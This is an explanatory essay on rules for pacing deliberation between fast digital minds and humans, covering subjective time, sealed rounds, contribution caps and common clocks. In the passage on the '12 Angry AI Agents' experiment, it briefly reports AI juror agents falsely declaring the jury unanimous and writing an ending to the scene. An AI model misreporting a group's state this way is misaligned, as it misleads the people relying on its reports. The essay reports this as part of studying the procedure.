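# Pacing rules for deliberation between fast and slow minds

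## How differences in thinking speed enter a shared deliberation

Pacing rules for deliberation govern how often, how much or how fast the members of a discussion may speak or think. Human assemblies have many such rules, including speaking limits, notice periods and adjournments, all based on the assumption that everyone present thinks at roughly the same rate. That assumption would no longer hold if digital minds took part. A digital mind is a detailed emulation of a particular human brain, or an artificial intelligence of some other design, running on computer hardware that can run the same program faster or slower. In a moral or political debate between digital minds and biological humans, one participant might do months of thinking while another slept for a night. Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for such a debate. Parts of one can be found in philosophy, futurism,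 fiction and computer science, and some of the distinctions below have no single author.

### The long reflection and who would take part

The long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps, shows the scale of the problem. The moral philosopher William MacAskill described it in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. It would then hold off from settling other stars, or from building any one kind of civilization, and spend a very long time asking what is valuable, perhaps with 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. MacAskill argues that a civilization that may last billions of years can spare ten thousand, much as a person can spare a few minutes before committing to a career. He also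 wanted as little as possible locked in at the start, including the method of moral inquiry. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same name in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and in the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection* he places the period after "existential security", the point at which humanity has secured its long-term potential.

Critics doubt that the two stages can be separated so clearly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes their objection that reaching safety would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space colonization, global governance and cognitive enhancement. The reflection's proponents want to postpone those same decisions. If the critics are right, humans and digital minds may have to deliberate together earlier than MacAskill imagined, and with much less time.

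Digital minds could enter such a debate as advisers. In a second interview from 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill suggested having artificial agents do moral philosophy and offer arguments while humans keep the judgement of right and wrong, or hand it over gradually, perhaps over a very long period. He thought it reckless to tell the machines to work out what is right and then do it. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, raised a similar possibility in its research agenda, which says civilization might reflect "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability" (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

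Fast minds could also enter a deliberation as members with interests of their own. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, with possible exceptions on some theories. They want superintelligent digital minds to play a major role in shaping the future. But they also hold that freedom of speech needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in that area, and they compare this to campaign finance laws that restrict the speech of billionaires. By that comparison, an outsized capacity to speak can justify special rules even when the speaker has full moral status. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further and argues that humans should pass most high-stakes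 decisions to well-tested, philosophically reflective AIs. One of the essay's three reasons, alongside virtue and intellect, is speed, since some threats may require faster decisions than any human can make.

Fast participants also change how long the deliberation takes. MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought in January 2026, treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for a society on course for a near-best future without having chosen its destination. He adds in a note that the reflection might not last long in calendar time, given how much thinking superintelligence could supply. Participants running at a thousand times human speed could fit 10,000 years of debate into ten calendar years, but people thinking at human speed would have only ten years to take part.

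### Subjective time and what speed costs

Two measures of time are therefore in play. Calendar time is the same for every participant. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind gets through, and Bostrom and Shulman's formula for it is wall-clock time multiplied by speed of computation. With *T* for calendar time, *S* for subjective time and *k* for the speed ratio, meaning how many times faster a mind runs than an ordinary human:

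*S* = *k* × *T*

On their view, running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience, in quantity and in quality.

How large *k* might become depends on hardware. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) notes that processors run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that electronic signals can also travel faster than nerve signals. It infers that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions of times, given enough hardware. The paper also argues that subjective time is the correct measure of such things as the benefit of a longer life. Whether deadlines should also be measured in subjective time is a separate ethical question.

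The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the costs of running minds at different speeds in most detail. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", and estimates that the cost of running one is proportional to its speed across a range that reaches at least a million times above and below the human rate. He takes the typical em to be a "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed. His blog post *Fast Em Bosses* explains that brains work through a great many slow cells operating in parallel, so much faster circuits can speed the process up a great deal before they reach their own limits. Beyond that range, cost rises faster than speed, and it approaches infinity at a maximum that Hanson puts at perhaps a billion times human speed. Proportionality also fails at the slow end. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains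 that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same memory, so once memory makes up most of the cost, slowing down further saves very little.

If cost is proportional to speed, an hour of subjective time costs about the same at any speed in the range, and a faster mind is one with a larger hardware budget per calendar day. Participants can therefore buy speed. Hanson expects ems to do this for important arguments and negotiations, because the more important the occasion, the more a party gains privately by out-thinking the others. But he also sees a pull toward similar speeds, because ems who often talk to each other do better when their speeds are close. A slow em, unlike a biological human, can move to faster hardware for the length of a meeting.

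These figures are forecasts based on assumptions about a competitive market in emulations. Hanson's typical speed reflects the jobs emulations would do and the signal delays across their cities. He also expected emulations to arrive while other forms of AI were still less than halfway to human ability, and that order now looks wrong. So *k* = 1000 is best read as a convenient reference value, at the bottom of the range that Shulman and Bostrom consider likely.

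### Ten rounds of one week

Suppose an assembly debates a question in ten rounds of a week each. A human member has 70 days, while a member running at *k* = 1000 has 70,000 subjective days, or about 192 years. Each round gives the fast member 19 years to prepare. While the human sleeps for eight hours, the fast member has eleven months to work alone. At *k* = 1,000,000, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, a single round would last about 19,000 subjective years, longer than the reflection MacAskill first proposed.

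All of these numbers are upper limits. They include every hour, even the human's nights, and are based on both members thinking about nothing else. A fast mind might pause between rounds or use the time for other work. Still, a human who spent every waking hour on the question would not noticeably narrow a gap of a thousand to one.

### Four things a rule could equalize

"Equal participation" can mean at least four things in this assembly: the same number of contributions, the same volume of text or speech, the same thinking time, or the same total thinking across all copies of a mind. A copy is a second running instance of the same digital mind, which adds thinking in parallel without making either instance faster. This list combines the limits on turns and length familiar from human meetings with number of copies and subjective duration, which Bostrom and Shulman list separately.

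Suppose that human and digital members each write 1,000 words per subjective day, that the fast mind runs at *k* = 1000, and that it can make 100 copies of itself, each with its own seat.

| The rule makes equal | For example | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contributions | Ten each | Length: up to 70,000 words from the human, 70 million from the fast mind |
| Volume | 10,000 words each | Number: one long essay, or hundreds of short replies. Thinking time: 70 days against 70,000 |
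| Thinking time per mind | 70 subjective days each | Calendar time: the fast mind finishes in under two hours. Total thinking: 100 copies have 7,000 days between them |
| Total thinking, copies included | 70 subjective days for the human, 70 for all the copies together | Number: each copy has about 17 hours to think, but together they can file 1,000 contributions to the human's ten |

Unequal volume also overloads the human reader, an effect the table leaves out. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 840,000 words in a week. The fast mind can produce seven million words per round, which would take that person more than eight weeks to read, so the human would either ignore most of the text or stop writing in order to read. Capping both the number and volume of contributions solves this problem, and the assembly then receives ten contributions of equal length from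 each member. The fast mind may still have spent 19 years on each of its contributions, drafting it and testing its arguments against objections.

Counting total thinking also requires deciding which instances to count together. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or an additional instance of the original. An assembly that gives the original and its copies a single allowance is treating the copies as additional instances, whether or not it means to.

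### Speed and numbers

Speed and copying can produce the same total thinking time. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson multiplies the number of minds by their speed, so a million ems running at a million times human speed match a trillion humans, before any allowance for talent. By that arithmetic, one mind at *k* = 1000 and a thousand copies at human speed would each yield 70,000 subjective days over ten weeks. If Hanson's cost estimate holds, they would also cost about the same, although the thousand copies need a thousand sets of memory.

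In a debate, the single fast mind has one seat and 192 years of continuous thought, in which each step can build on the one before. The copies have at most 70 days each, but they may have a thousand seats and can read a thousand documents at once. A cap of one contribution per member per round restricts the fast mind severely and the copies very little. Slowing every mind to human speed has the opposite effect. Voting raises the same issue. Hanson judges that one vote per em would work badly, while votes weighted by speed seem feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production.

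The clearest current example of machine thinking at scale depended more on the number of agents than on their speed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified the proof, which establishes one of the statements in the official formulation of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours, which comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or some 100 agent-years. The true figure is probably lower, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company moved agents over from other problems partway through. Each agent had at most 88 hours, and a single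 agent would have had to run 10,000 times faster to fit 880,000 hours of work into that time.

The agents were also quick individually. OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Over 880,000 agent-hours, that averages around 40 tokens a second per agent, many times the rate of human speech. This is a crude average of output, and there is no agreed way to convert it into subjective time. The agents also had to coordinate, which a single very fast mind would not. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to pool the most useful findings of separate groups. An assembly with 10,000 such agents would still have 10,000 participants to hear even if it slowed each of them to a human pace.

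There are three positions on how to handle unequal thinking speed. The first limits speaking, so that every mind may think as fast as it likes but contribute only at set times or in set amounts. The second limits thinking, either by slowing fast minds to a common pace or by giving every participant the same amount of subjective time. The third limits neither and lets fast minds use their speed to add whatever they can to the debate.

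## Limits on speaking: synchronized rounds and caps on contributions

Rules on speaking are practical mainly because anyone can check them. A clerk can count contributions and words, and a timestamp shows whether a text arrived before the deadline. An inspector checking how long a digital mind had spent thinking would need access to the hardware it ran on, and probably to its private records. Members who distrust each other can therefore agree more easily to limit speaking than to limit thinking time.

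Such rules also take little away from the fast members. If some digital minds have the moral status of persons, as Bostrom and Shulman think possible, slowing one down changes how it lives, whereas every assembly already makes its members wait their turn. The assembly also still benefits from the speed, because a mind that may speak once a week can spend the rest of the week looking for mistakes in its own case and then present the result in a text short enough for a human to read.

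Without rules, a fast member can flood the others with text and reply before anyone else has finished a sentence. Suppose a human needs an hour to write an answer. In that hour, two members running at *k* = 1000 have about 42 subjective days, enough to raise an objection, argue it through and move on to something else before the human's answer arrives. Synchronized rounds limit the speed of replies, while caps limit their volume.

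### The water clock and rules of order

Athenian courts limited speeches by water clock from the end of the fifth century BC until at least the end of the fourth. The clock was an open pot with a small spout near its base, and a speaker had to finish before the water ran out. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* lists the allowances for private suits in choes, a measure of about 3.2 litres. Each side had ten choes for its first speech and three for its second in suits over more than 5,000 drachmas, seven and two in suits over 1,000 to 5,000, and five and two in smaller suits. Suzanne Young, in *An Athenian Clepsydra*, tested a surviving clock from about 400 BC and found that two choes took six minutes to run out. At that rate, each side had about 39 minutes in total in the largest suits and 21 in the smallest, though Aristotle wrote decades later and the clocks of his time may have run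 differently.

The court chose the clock's overseer by lot, to guard against cheating. The stream weakened as the pot emptied, so the speaker and the audience could both see that time was short. The overseer stopped the flow while the clerk read out a law or an affidavit, so documents did not use up a speaker's time. In cases where the penalty could be death, exile or loss of civil rights, the court instead measured out a day of standard length, gave each party an equal share of the water, and let the clock run even during the documents. A modern assembly would also have to decide whether supporting material counts towards the limit. If appendices do not count, a member who can write seven million words a week will put its arguments there.

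The Athenians equalized speaking time before the jurors but did not limit preparation. A litigant could work on a speech for months, or pay a professional to write it, and would still get the same time on the water clock as an opponent who had prepared overnight.

*The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) offers a justification for rules of this kind. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a society may limit basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and the political liberties, only for the sake of other basic liberties, and never for the public good in general. But he distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. A restriction on the content of speech forbids people to argue for certain religious, philosophical or political doctrines, or to discuss facts that bear on the justice of their society. Rules of order only schedule the discussion. They are necessary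 because "not everyone can speak at once", and they leave the liberty intact as long as they protect what Rawls calls its central range of application.

By this standard, a sealed weekly round is regulation. So is a cap, unless it is too small for anyone to state an argument. Such a cap would cut into the central range even if it applied to every doctrine alike. Larger caps can still have uneven effects, because a familiar position takes fewer words to explain than an unfamiliar one.

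Rawls had human citizens in mind, and the scarcity he describes arises in a meeting hall, where two people talking at once drown each other out. In a written debate, ten thousand members can contribute at once without interfering with each other, but the time to read their contributions is scarce. Rawls's argument still applies if rules of order exist partly for the listeners. Alexander Meiklejohn, the American philosopher whom Rawls cites for the distinction, believed that they do. He held that citizens discuss a question so that they can vote on it wisely, and that free discussion in that sense does not include a right to talk without limit.

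Rawls also includes freedom of thought in his list of basic liberties, which gives some support for regulating speech rather than thinking. That support is modest because freedom of thought ordinarily means freedom to form and hold one's own views, and a digital mind slowed to human pace could still do both.

### A lockstep round, step by step

No author has set out a synchronized round for minds of very different speeds, but most of its parts can be taken from existing practices. A one-week round could run as follows.

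1. *Open.* On Monday the chair announces the question and publishes the record so far.
2. *Submit.* For three days each member may hand in one sealed contribution, which no other member can read.
3. *Close.* At the deadline the chair stops accepting texts and notes which members have sent nothing.
4. *Publish.* The chair releases all the contributions at the same moment.
5. *Read.* For four days the members read, and nobody may contribute.
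6. *Repeat or stop.* The members vote, and the chair opens another round unless a stopping rule applies.

Synchronized rounds limit the advantage of speed mainly by keeping texts sealed until the deadline. If texts became visible as they came in, a member running at *k* = 1000 could wait until one minute before the deadline, then spend nearly 17 subjective hours reading and answering everything submitted so far. Sealing removes this advantage, much as frequent batch auctions would in stock markets by handling all the orders from a short interval together. Members who do not trust the chair to keep the texts secret can use a cryptographic commitment. Each member first publishes a short code computed from its text, then releases the text after the deadline, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the text has not changed.

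The rounds also limit how far an exchange can develop. In ten rounds, a claim and the successive replies to it can form a chain of at most ten contributions, no matter how fast the members are.

Computer science has an exact version of this arrangement in the synchronous model of distributed computing, the field that studies how separate machines solve a problem by exchanging messages. *Temporal Locality in Online Algorithms* (2021) defines the model for a network of *n* machines, or nodes, where each node *v*ᵢ at first knows only its own input *x*ᵢ. In every round *t* = 1, 2, … all the nodes carry out three steps in parallel:

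1. send messages to their neighbours;
2. receive messages from their neighbours;
3. update their own state.

An algorithm has running time *T* if every node has stopped and declared its output *y*ᵢ by the end of round *T*. Running time counts rounds, regardless of how many hours each one takes. Nodes send their messages before receiving any in each round, so no message can depend on another from the same round. The sealed submissions have the same property.

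Other versions of the model add conditions that an assembly would want. In *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015), each process sends at most one message to every other process per round, the recipient knows who sent it, every message arrives, and a process can detect that a message is missing. Detecting a missing message depends on the deadline. In an open-ended conversation, the others cannot tell whether a silent member is thinking, asleep or gone. *Silence* (2018) allows for machines that crash in the middle of a round, after their messages have reached only some of the others. The same failure in an assembly would leave members with different records of the debate, which is a reason to publish contributions centrally instead of sending thousands of private mailings.

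*Operational methods in semantics* (2025) describes lockstep, as a first approximation, as everyone moving at one speed, then gives two definitions of an "instant", its term for a round. In the first, each process performs a locally defined amount of work per instant. In the second, looser one, a process may perform any finite number of actions, and the instant ends when every process has either finished or is waiting for an event that cannot occur. The looser definition fits an assembly that limits only speaking, because a fast member may do 19 years of thinking within a round or none at all. It also makes every round last as long as the slowest member needs. A fixed weekly deadline avoids that wait, but a member who misses it loses that turn.

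The model assumes that reading takes no time. *Temporal Locality in Online Algorithms* explains that, with no limit on message size, any algorithm that finishes in *T* rounds is equivalent to one in which each node sends everything it knows to all its neighbours in every round. In an assembly everyone is everyone's neighbour, so one round would spread everything any member knew at the start. Human assemblies need more rounds because reading is slow and because people discover many of their objections only while arguing. An assembly that copied the model exactly would have perfectly fair timing, but its human members would still face more text than they could read.

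### Delphi and the use of summaries

The closest human precedent for the whole sequence is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. A facilitator sends each expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then returns a summary, typically the middle estimate and the spread, with the reasons given by experts whose answers were far from the rest. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. The designers wanted to reduce the influence of reputation, forceful personalities and pressure to agree with the group.

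Delphi's summaries let a human who could not read ten thousand answers read a median and a page of dissenting reasons instead. But the facilitator decides which reasons go on that page, and a moral debate may have no median to report. Anonymity would protect readers from deferring to an argument's author, since they would not know that a mind with 19 years of preparation wrote it. It would also prevent them from seeing whose interests the argument served.

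### When to stop

A debate in rounds needs a rule for ending, since some member can always ask for one more. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, used stopping rules that an assembly could borrow almost unchanged. The experiment gave twelve AI agents the personalities of the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men* and had them debate its murder case. A separate component chose one speaker at a time and made sure that the juror who dissents in the film got turns even when in the minority. Every twelve turns, all the jurors declared a vote. The debate ended when they were unanimous, when no votes had changed for three voting rounds in a row, or after 150 turns.

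No run reached the 150-turn limit. Ersoz ran the debate 18 times with two language models that were already old by 2026, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, and the runs lasted 36 to 84 turns. Seventeen ended in a hung jury. The other, a Llama-4-Scout run in which the jurors had no assigned starting vote, ended in an acquittal after 64 turns.

Ersoz concludes that the hung juries were genuine impasses and had not just run out of time. That is a fair reading of the votes, but a run that stops at turn 36 gives twelve jurors an average of only three turns each, and a person can move a long way towards another view before changing their vote. An assembly could allow for this by asking members to report their confidence as well as their votes, and by counting a shift in confidence as movement. It would also have to settle in advance what happens after a deadlock, because if the existing policy stays in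 force, its supporters gain by holding their position for three rounds.

Ersoz also describes jurors, most often running on Llama-4-Scout, who falsely declared the jury unanimous and then wrote an ending to the scene. This did not affect the procedure, which counted structured votes and ignored claims about them. The experiment is weak evidence of how often AI juries deadlock, because it had only three runs for each combination of model and instructions, and an AI system chose the speakers. It is more useful as a test of the stopping rules, because it shows that only the early stop had any effect.

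The equivalent in the weekly procedure would be a maximum of ten rounds, with an earlier end after a unanimous vote or three votes without a change. Because the rule counts rounds, a faster processor cannot bring the end closer. But the three unchanged votes would still cover about three weeks of thought for the human and about 57 subjective years for a member at *k* = 1000.

### What a cap on each author does to the total

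Academic conferences have recently run a large, unplanned test of contribution caps. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions each for 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that AI tools have since made it much easier to write papers on important problems, even for authors who do not understand them. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or many more without new policies, and feared that the committee could no longer discuss papers properly, so they limited each author to five submissions.

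In early November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number and above the top of the forecast. Some may have dropped out since, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper as withdrawn if its authors had not uploaded a talk by 16 November. The cap allowed this increase because a limit of *c* papers per author only limits the total to *c* times the number of authors, and STOC did not limit the number of authors. At five papers each, 333 people writing alone could have produced the whole list. The figure doesn't prove that the cap failed, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

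ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is a much larger conference and had a similar experience. It limited each author to 20 papers for 2027. The organizers aimed the rule at extreme cases, and fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. By STOC's figures, ICLR submissions still rose from 20,000 to 60,000. A cap that hardly anyone reaches can stop one participant from flooding the process, but it does little when many participants each add a paper or two.

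ICLR has a second cap, based on the supply of reviewers. The conference relies on authors to review each other's work, and for 2027 an author may appear on at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In 2026 such papers made up about 20% of submissions. The organizers rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The rule lets people contribute more if they bring reviewers. It would work poorly in an assembly of fast and slow members, where the scarce resource is human reading time and adding a fast member doesn't provide any more of it.

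Capping each person's contributions also requires someone to know who is contributing, which conflicts with Delphi's anonymity. STOC abandoned anonymous submission for 2027, partly because its other new rules would be hard to apply without names and partly so that authors would take responsibility for their work. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, then publishes them all when the review ends, including those of rejected authors. Similarly, the chair of an assembly could use names to enforce the cap during the debate, keep them from the other participants, and release them afterwards.

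### Number, length and reading load

An assembly can cap the number of contributions each member makes, the length of each one, or the total amount of text everyone has to read. ICLR's formatting rules cap length directly, allowing nine pages of main text at submission. STOC instead limits how much committee members have to read. Its call for papers sets no page limit, but members need not read past the first twelve pages, apart from the abstract and table of contents.

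Neither approach settles the total. Nine pages from each of 60,000 submissions comes to 540,000 pages. For an assembly of *n* members, each making *c* contributions of up to *w* words per round, a human can read the whole round only if

*n* × *c* × *w* ≤ *R*

where *R* is the number of words a person can read in the time available. At the earlier reading rate of 120,000 words a day, the four-day reading period gives *R* = 480,000. The table applies four possible rules to an assembly of 240 members, and then to the same assembly after 10,000 AI agents have joined it.

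| Rule for each round | 240 members | 10,240 members |
|---|---|---|
| One contribution each, of any length | No limit on the total | No limit on the total |
| Any number of contributions, up to 2,000 words each | No limit on the total | No limit on the total |
| One contribution each, up to 2,000 words | 480,000 words, or four days of reading | About 20 million words, or 171 days of reading |
| 480,000 words in total, in equal shares | 2,000 words each | 47 words each |

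Capping both the number and the length of contributions works well while the membership is small. As the membership grows, the assembly must either keep a useful allowance for each member and accept that no human will read everything, or keep the total readable and cut each member's share to a sentence or two. By Rawls's standard, a share of 47 words would fail to protect the central range of free speech.

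Every way around this gives up equal, direct speech for every member. Members could form groups that each submit a single text. The chair could draw the week's speakers by lot, giving about one member in 43 the full 2,000 words. Or humans could use AI systems to read for them. STOC lets its reviewers use language models as support but expects them to make their own judgements. However, a reviewer checks a limited number of papers. A human facing 20 million words would depend almost completely on the summary, and whoever produced it would gain the power of a Delphi facilitator.

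Grouping also raises the problem of what counts as one participant, which Athenian courts faced too. Demosthenes' speech *Against Macartatus* comes from an inheritance dispute in which the court gave each of five claimants an amphora of water, equal to twelve choes, and three more choes for a reply. The speaker, pleading for one claimant, complained that he had only a fifth of the water while the other four backed up each other's false stories. At the rate Young measured, the four had about three hours between them and the speaker had 45 minutes. This is one side's account, but the division of water follows from the rule that each claimant got an equal amount.

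The Athenian rule for the most serious cases avoided the problem by dividing the day between the accuser and the defendant. An assembly could likewise give equal allowances to positions instead of members. But the sides in a debate about what is valuable are not set from the start, as they are in a trial. Someone would have to decide which positions were distinct enough to deserve an allowance, and that decision comes closer to regulating content than any limit on the number of words.

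### Thinking between rounds

Even combined perfectly, rounds and caps don't regulate the time between contributions, so a member at *k* = 1000 still has its 19 years to prepare each text. Several fast members could also hold a long private debate during the four-day reading period and bring only its conclusions to the assembly. The human members would receive texts that met the length and timing rules but gave no sign of how much work had gone into them.

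Adjusting the length of the rounds cannot correct this, because the fast member gets a thousand times as much thinking time as the human in a round of any length. In a round of *T* days it has (*k* − 1) × *T* more days of thinking than the human, which comes to 6,993 days for a one-week round and 13,986 for a two-week round. Shorter rounds narrow this gap but leave the human too little time to read.

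## Limits on thinking: a common clock and budgets of subjective time

The case for limiting thought starts from those 19 years. A human member has one week to answer what the others have published. In the same week, a member at *k* = 1000 can list the replies a human is likely to make, draft an answer to each, and test different wordings on simulated readers. Its human readers can't find a weakness in the resulting text within a week, and they can't tell whether the position is right or its author had time to remove the flaws. If two positions are equally good, the one with the faster advocates will look better. Equal turns don't correct this advantage, so on this view fairness requires equal thinking time.

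Human assemblies already tolerate gaps this large, though. A moral philosopher near retirement may have spent 50,000 hours on a subject to which a voter gives ten, a ratio of 5,000 to one. The best answer is that the philosopher did most of that thinking before the debate opened, rival philosophers have had just as long, and everyone replies at a human pace during the debate. A fast mind can do decades of thinking after reading its opponent's latest text. So the argument is stronger for thinking done during the debate than for thinking done beforehand.

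A common clock would equalize how much participants can think by having everyone run at the same speed. Fast minds would have to throttle (run more slowly) or pause to keep pace with others. A subjective-time budget would instead give each participant a fixed amount of thinking time for the question, to use at any speed.

### Keeping pace with the slowest

In Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994), brain emulations called Copies run slower than people. According to Egan's synopsis (2007), the main character's Copies run seventeen times slower than real time, and those who must share processors with other users run thirty or sixty times slower, or worse. Copies at different speeds cannot easily talk, so some choose a common clock by meeting in Slow Clubs, where everyone who enters agrees to run at the rate of the slowest person present.

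No billionaires attend the clubs. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), a scholarly reading of the novel, describes poorer Copies as relegated to them, although Egan makes entry voluntary. Both descriptions can be true, because a voluntary clock mostly attracts those with little speed to lose. A Copy at a slowdown of 30 gives up half its pace to join one at 60, while a mind at *k* = 1000 would give up 99.9% to join humans. A voluntary clock would probably slow only the members who least needed slowing, so an assembly would have to make the common clock a condition of membership.

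The clubs' rule also lets one very slow member slow everyone down. Hanson's imagined economy includes "milli-ems", emulations that run at a thousandth of human speed. If one of them joined, an hour's discussion would take six weeks, and biological humans could not slow down to match. Egan gives one rich Copy a staff of humans with modified brains who can switch to his slower pace at will. Without such technology, the only workable common speed for a mixed assembly is *k* = 1. Fast digital members would slow down to it, and slower ones would move to better hardware for the session.

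It is easier to match others' pace in conversation than in thought. In another scene, two slowed Copies talk with a human visitor who seems to match their speed. One of them suspects that the visitor is holding two or three other meetings during gaps in the conversation and has left a mask to animate his face. A member of an assembly could likewise reply at human intervals while thinking at full speed between sentences, so a common clock has to govern the speed of the hardware as well as the timing of replies.

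### Shared speeds without a rule

Emulations that often talk to each other might settle at shared speeds without any rule. Hanson predicts that speeds will form clumps, each about eight times faster than the one below, and that cities may divide into regions for different speeds. If one clump ran at human speed, the next four would run at about 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times that speed. He says on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that emulations that often talk to humans would run at close to human speed.

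Human politics already handles eightfold differences in thinking time. Someone who works on an issue for 40 hours a week has roughly that advantage over someone who gives it five. An assembly might therefore accept a range of speeds, say from *k* = 1 to *k* = 8, instead of requiring exact equality.

Convenience alone would not keep members inside the band, however. Conversation gives them a reason to share a speed, but only a weak one if they exchange one text a week. A fast mind can run at *k* = 1000 between the humans' contributions and lose nothing, since it can read each one when it arrives. Clumping could also harden the divisions between groups. Hanson expects it to produce a class system, with the faster clumps ranking higher.

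Hanson's alternative is to speed up the slower party for the length of a meeting. For two digital minds, one at *k* = 1 and the other at *k* = 1000, a meeting of one subjective hour takes an hour of calendar time if the fast one slows down, but only 3.6 seconds if the slow one speeds up. The computing cost is about the same either way, although Hanson warns that moving to different hardware could be expensive. Signal delays also limit how fast a meeting can run. Minds at *k* = 1000 need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. By the same arithmetic, minds at human speed can be 15,000 kilometres apart, so a live worldwide assembly would have to run near *k* = 1 even if every member were digital.

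Matching speeds during a meeting does not make the parties equal. In Hanson's example, the front-line managers of a firm speed up to meet a single very fast boss, who expects them to leave their emotions open to inspection. Hanson thinks that when minds of different speeds meet, the slower one will naturally be more transparent and the faster one more opaque. Running both at the same speed for the meeting would presumably reduce that difference, but the boss would still have far more subjective time between meetings to plan the next one.

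Biological humans could not speed up. Bostrom and Shulman expect that uploaded humans could think orders of magnitude faster, so a person could join a fast debate by becoming an emulation, but that is a lot to require of someone who wants to take part in an assembly. In Egan's novel, a dying woman accepts that Copies are intelligent but refuses to have her brain scanned because she would not consider a later Copy to be herself.

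### Slowing and pausing

A mind can also match the human pace on average without running slowly. One built for *k* = 1000 could run at full speed for 86.4 seconds in every 24 hours and stop for the rest. It would get through one subjective day per calendar day, just as it would running continuously at *k* = 1.

In Karl Schroeder's novel *Lockstep* (2014), all members of a civilization hibernate for thirty years, wake for a month, and hibernate again. Schroeder devised the arrangement so that people could travel between distant worlds at about 3% of the speed of light and return to find that no more time had passed at home than for them. Worlds join by contract, according to Centauri Dreams' *Thoughts on Karl Schroeder's 'Lockstep'* (2014). The sleepers notice very little because their ordinary beds put them into deep hibernation on one night each month, as Schroeder explained in the science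 fiction magazine Lightspeed.

In an assembly, slowing a fast mind suits live debate because the mind can then hold a conversation with a human, whereas a paused mind answers in a burst and then goes silent. Pausing suits written rounds, since there is nothing to answer between them and the paused mind's hardware is free for other work.

Pausing also leaves a mind unable to protect itself. In *Permutation City*, a weather-control project buys up so much computing power that a Copy called Peer does not run for more than ten hours. He feels no gap and sees no harm in it, but his friend Kate is alarmed that outsiders who need the computers can stop them both at any time. Schroeder's sleepers face raids by "realtimers", people who stay awake. Gizmodo's *The Worldbuilding in Lockstep Is So Good It Will Make You Giddy* describes the novel's villain as a corporate regime that controls space by controlling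 how people experience time. An official who could pause a single assembly member could do so on the day of a vote. A member who was only slowed could still object. An assembly that used pausing would need to fix the timetable in advance and let no one pause a single member.

*Lockstep* shows another limit of a common clock, that it binds only those who join. Forty years inside the lockstep are about 14,000 years outside, so a realtimer lives roughly 360 times as fast as a member. Commenters on Schroeder's essay asked why any world would join on those terms. An assembly that slowed its members down would similarly put them at a disadvantage against fast minds that had never joined.

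### A delayed AI referee

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tried a small version of a common clock. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an online game for real money. In each round, the players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee divided it among them. Each group played one game under an AI referee and another under a trained human, then voted for the one they preferred. The AI won 63.3% of the votes.

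The AI could divide the money instantly, and players might have voted for it just because faster rounds earned them more per hour. To rule this out, the researchers delayed each of its decisions by a time drawn from people's response times in a pilot study. The AI still won, although its decisions took 40.36 seconds on average and the human referees' took 33.14. Among the 61 human referees, the researchers found no significant link between response time and votes.

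The delay made the waiting times similar, but the network still had its answer long before the players saw it. It had also practised on about five million simulated games under its own rules, whereas each human referee had practised on three full games and a shorter refresher. The researchers point out that the humans presumably brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. Even so, the response times alone would have made an unequal contest look even. The delay removed speed as a reason for the votes, as the researchers needed, but a fair debate would need more. DeepMind's cap on how often its StarCraft program AlphaStar could act likewise limited the program's output.

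The players' own clock was closer to a Slow Club, because each round moved on only when the slowest of the four had answered. So that no one could hold up the others indefinitely, players had two minutes per screen and four minutes for the vote. A program that answered at random replaced anyone who ran out of time twice. A political assembly could adopt the time limits, but it could hardly replace its members with such a program.

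### Thinking time on a chess clock

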